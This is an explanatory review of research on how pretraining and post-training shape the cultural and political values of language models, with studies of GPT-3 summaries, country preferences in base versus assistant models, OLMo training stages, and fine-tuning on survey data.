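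One text, from an Australian firearms law, describes owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. In one summary, GPT-3 warned that the government would eventually take away everyone's guns and no longer let people defend themselves, and it urged Australians to contact their representatives. It also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on supposed natural differences between the sexes, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a call for immigration control. GPT-3 better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language written to satisfy many countries is harder to distort. The web may also contain many faithful summaries of these documents for a model to imitate.

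GPT-3 had an American slant before modern post-training existed, so post-training can't have caused it. The evidence is otherwise weak. Johnson and colleagues chose examples to illustrate the problem, judged them jointly with American values in mind, and used a model that OpenAI kept changing without notice. They had no model trained on Australian text for comparison.

Most English writing about gun laws is probably American, and much of it urges readers to contact a politician. GPT-3 may simply have continued the text as the kind of document most common in its training data. But according to Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, people follow norms in the same way, so this explanation doesn't make the result unimportant.

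### The same model before and after post-training

Many developers of open models release both the base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can ask both the same questions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of models. They described disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and names to remove any habit of favouring the first option. The preference for a country is

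preference = ln(P(country) / P(opponent))

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The table shows the four Chinese models' preference for China when asked in English.

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | 2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |

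Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China, and all three Western ones (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) moved away from it. If each direction were equally likely, at least six of the seven models would move toward their developer's side about one time in 16. Only Qwen ended up with a clear preference for China, going from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

Bladon and Bent conclude that these preferences originate in post-training. The Qwen result counts strongly against the idea that a model simply inherits a preference from Chinese text. But Bladon and Bent can't rule out that base models have preferences that the test doesn't bring out.

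In their own data, asking in Chinese moved all seven base models toward China, by 0.06 to 0.81. By chance, all seven would move in the same direction only about once in 64 tries. The Chinese versions of the disputes imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. A base model continues the kind of text it is given, so one trained on a lot of state news should lean toward China after a passage in that style. This fits what Waight and colleagues found when they added such text to Llama 2. Pretraining may make models lean toward China in certain contexts, and post-training may determine how much they do so by default.

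### Where the narrowing starts

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to produce answers like the ones that people or other models rated higher. OLMo, a family of open models, has public versions from each stage, which Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used to find out when answers start to concentrate on a few countries.

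In the main test, five of the eight finished assistants mentioned Japan more than any other foreign country, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini had a tie for first place. The table shows how OLMo models answered in English at each training stage. Evenness is 1 if the model mentions every country equally often, and lower if a few countries dominate.

| Model | Countries, base | Evenness, base | Countries, after example answers | Evenness, after example answers | Countries, final | Evenness, final |
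|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 102 | 0.84 | 151 | 0.63 | 158 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 88 | 0.77 | 151 | 0.65 | 161 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 114 | 0.74 | 145 | 0.66 | 124 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 114 | 0.74 | 121 | 0.66 | 127 | 0.68 |

Training on example answers made every model mention countries less evenly, mainly because mentions of Japan and the United States rose sharply. Preference training then changed little. In seven of eight other pairs of base and assistant models, the assistant model also mentioned countries less evenly than the base model.

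The size of the drop depends on how the researchers calculated evenness. The usual method divides a measure of spread by the logarithm of the number of countries mentioned, so for the same spread, a model that mentions more countries scores lower. If the researchers used this method, a model that mentions N countries with an evenness of E has the same spread as one that divides its answers equally among N^E countries. For OLMo 2 7B, N^E falls from about 49 in the base version to 26 in the final version. For OLMo 2 32B, it rises from about 31 to 37, so the model's answers would have become more varied overall even as Japan and the United States gained.

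Japan's prominence also shows that post-training doesn't simply make models more Western. But this test counts the countries that models choose as examples and doesn't measure values. An assistant that chooses Japan could describe Japanese family life accurately or repeat what American visitors say about it.

The contents of post-training data may explain the narrowing. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled the cultural content of datasets from every stage of training. Explicit references to culture fell sharply after pretraining, while data for specialised tasks, drawn from a few parts of the world, came to dominate. They argue that better prompts can't make up for what the data lacks. However, labels for explicit content would miss norms that are only implied, as when an example answer encourages a user to put her own wishes first without mentioning any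 country.

### How example answers set a model's opinions

Researchers can more easily find the source of a model's opinions when they do the post-training themselves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned one copy of each on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Every few hundred training steps, they asked the models questions from a set of 550 on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

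WildChat and Alpaca were not meant to teach opinions, but models trained on them quickly picked up the stance of their examples. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, where 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

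Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference training changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets differ mostly in style. This somewhat understates the effect on climate change, where two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. When they rewarded support for immigration, one method raised it by 0.53. Another had no effect, because it penalises the model for moving away from where it started. Preference training can therefore change a model's values a great deal with suitable data and a suitable method.

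WildChat's neutral answers probably come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A neutral answer about immigration may therefore reflect a cautious style more than a value. Any company that trains on conversations like WildChat's, whatever its country, passes on some of OpenAI's choices. This could be one reason why Chinese models often answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, though none of these studies tests it. Bhatia and colleagues also left the role of pretraining for later work.

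### Training on survey answers

Developers could try to make a model represent a society better by training it on that society's survey answers. In an early attempt, Ramezani and Xu improved a model's estimates for non-English-speaking countries but made its estimates for English-speaking countries slightly less accurate.

Czolgowski and Iyasele found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned each model on fewer than 1,200 answers from the five groups it matched worst, which took under 15 minutes. For Bielik, the Polish model, the mismatch fell by 16.8 percent, and the match improved for all five groups. Its five worst-matched groups were all American before fine-tuning and all groups of older Chinese people afterwards.

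The ranking could change even if the match for older Chinese people stayed the same, since fixing the worst cases always leaves other groups at the bottom. But after comparing results by country, Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that training moved the error from one population to another. This could happen if the model learned to shift everyone's answers in one direction, which would improve the match for groups on one side and worsen it for those on the other.

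Training on many countries at once can have a different drawback. In Zhang, Xu and Zhang's study, it made the six models' answers for different countries much more alike. Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) also found that training on the WVS can make a model portray different cultures as more alike.

Gains can carry over to questions that were not in the training data. Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested models trained on Reddit posts rather than survey answers. These models came closer to real group members' answers on single WVS questions, but not to the correlations between those answers.

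### What quick learning would imply

How far a small amount of training carries over can reveal what a model knew beforehand. Suppose that a society's average answer to a question depends on where the society lies on the axis from openness to conservation:

answer = a + b·x

Here x is the society's position, and a and b depend on the question. Suppose a question about obedience has a = 5 and b = 2, and one about adventure has a = 6 and b = −1.5. A model that already has these numbers can use a single Ghanaian average of 7 on obedience to work out that x is 1 (5 + 2x = 7), and so predict 4.5 on adventure (6 − 1.5). A model that hasn't learned how the questions are related can't use the obedience answer to predict the adventure one. To predict Ghana's averages on a survey with 143 questions, the first model has to learn one number and the second has to learn 143.

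If a little training on obedience improved a model's answers about adventure, religion and working mothers, the model had probably learned during pretraining how these topics are related. The speed of the changes in Bhatia and colleagues' models and the effect of 6,400 documents on Llama 2 suggest that later training often selects among attitudes a model can already express. But neither study measured how Schwartz's values were related to each other before and after training.

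The same result could occur if the model had memorized Ghana's published survey results and needed only a cue to reproduce them, or if it had learned to choose higher numbers on every question. To rule these out, researchers would test the model on new surveys, especially on questions where Ghanaians depart from the usual pattern. For example, students in Ghana might value both obedience and personal success highly. A model that had learned about Ghana would predict this combination, but one that relied on a general link between values would miss it.

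### The missing experiment

Pretraining identical models on different societies' writing would directly test whether values come from training text. One model could learn only from text by Americans and another only from text by Ghanaians, with the same number of words and the same mix of news, fiction and conversation. If all the text were in English, language couldn't explain differences between the models. Researchers would remove published surveys and papers about Schwartz's theory, and train several copies of each model, because random differences in training also affect answers.

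They would then post-train two versions of each model, one with example answers and ratings from Americans and the other with example answers and ratings from Ghanaians. The table shows one possible result, using invented scores. Each score, from 1 to 10, is how strongly a model agrees that a grown daughter should follow her parents' wishes.

| | American post-training | Ghanaian post-training |
|---|---|---|
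| American text | 3 | 6 |
| Ghanaian text | 4 | 7 |

In this example, changing the text moves the answer by one point and changing the post-training moves it by three, so most of the default answer would come from post-training.

The same models could test the other two claims. If both base models linked honouring parents with obedience and custom when playing many different characters, a model could learn the common pattern from either society's writing alone. If the American model also predicted Ghanaian opinion nearly as well as the Ghanaian model, American writing about other places would be more informative than critics expect.

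No one appears to have run this experiment, and a shortage of text is a serious obstacle. There is far less public writing by Ghanaians than by Americans, and both models could be trained on only as much text as the smaller collection contains. They might then be too weak to answer survey questions sensibly. Indian or Nigerian English would provide more text. An easier version would follow Waight and colleagues and continue the pretraining of one existing model on different societies' novels, forums and advice columns. Because the starting model would already have read a great deal of American text, this version could measure how far new text shifts a model's values, but not what a model would have learned without the American text.
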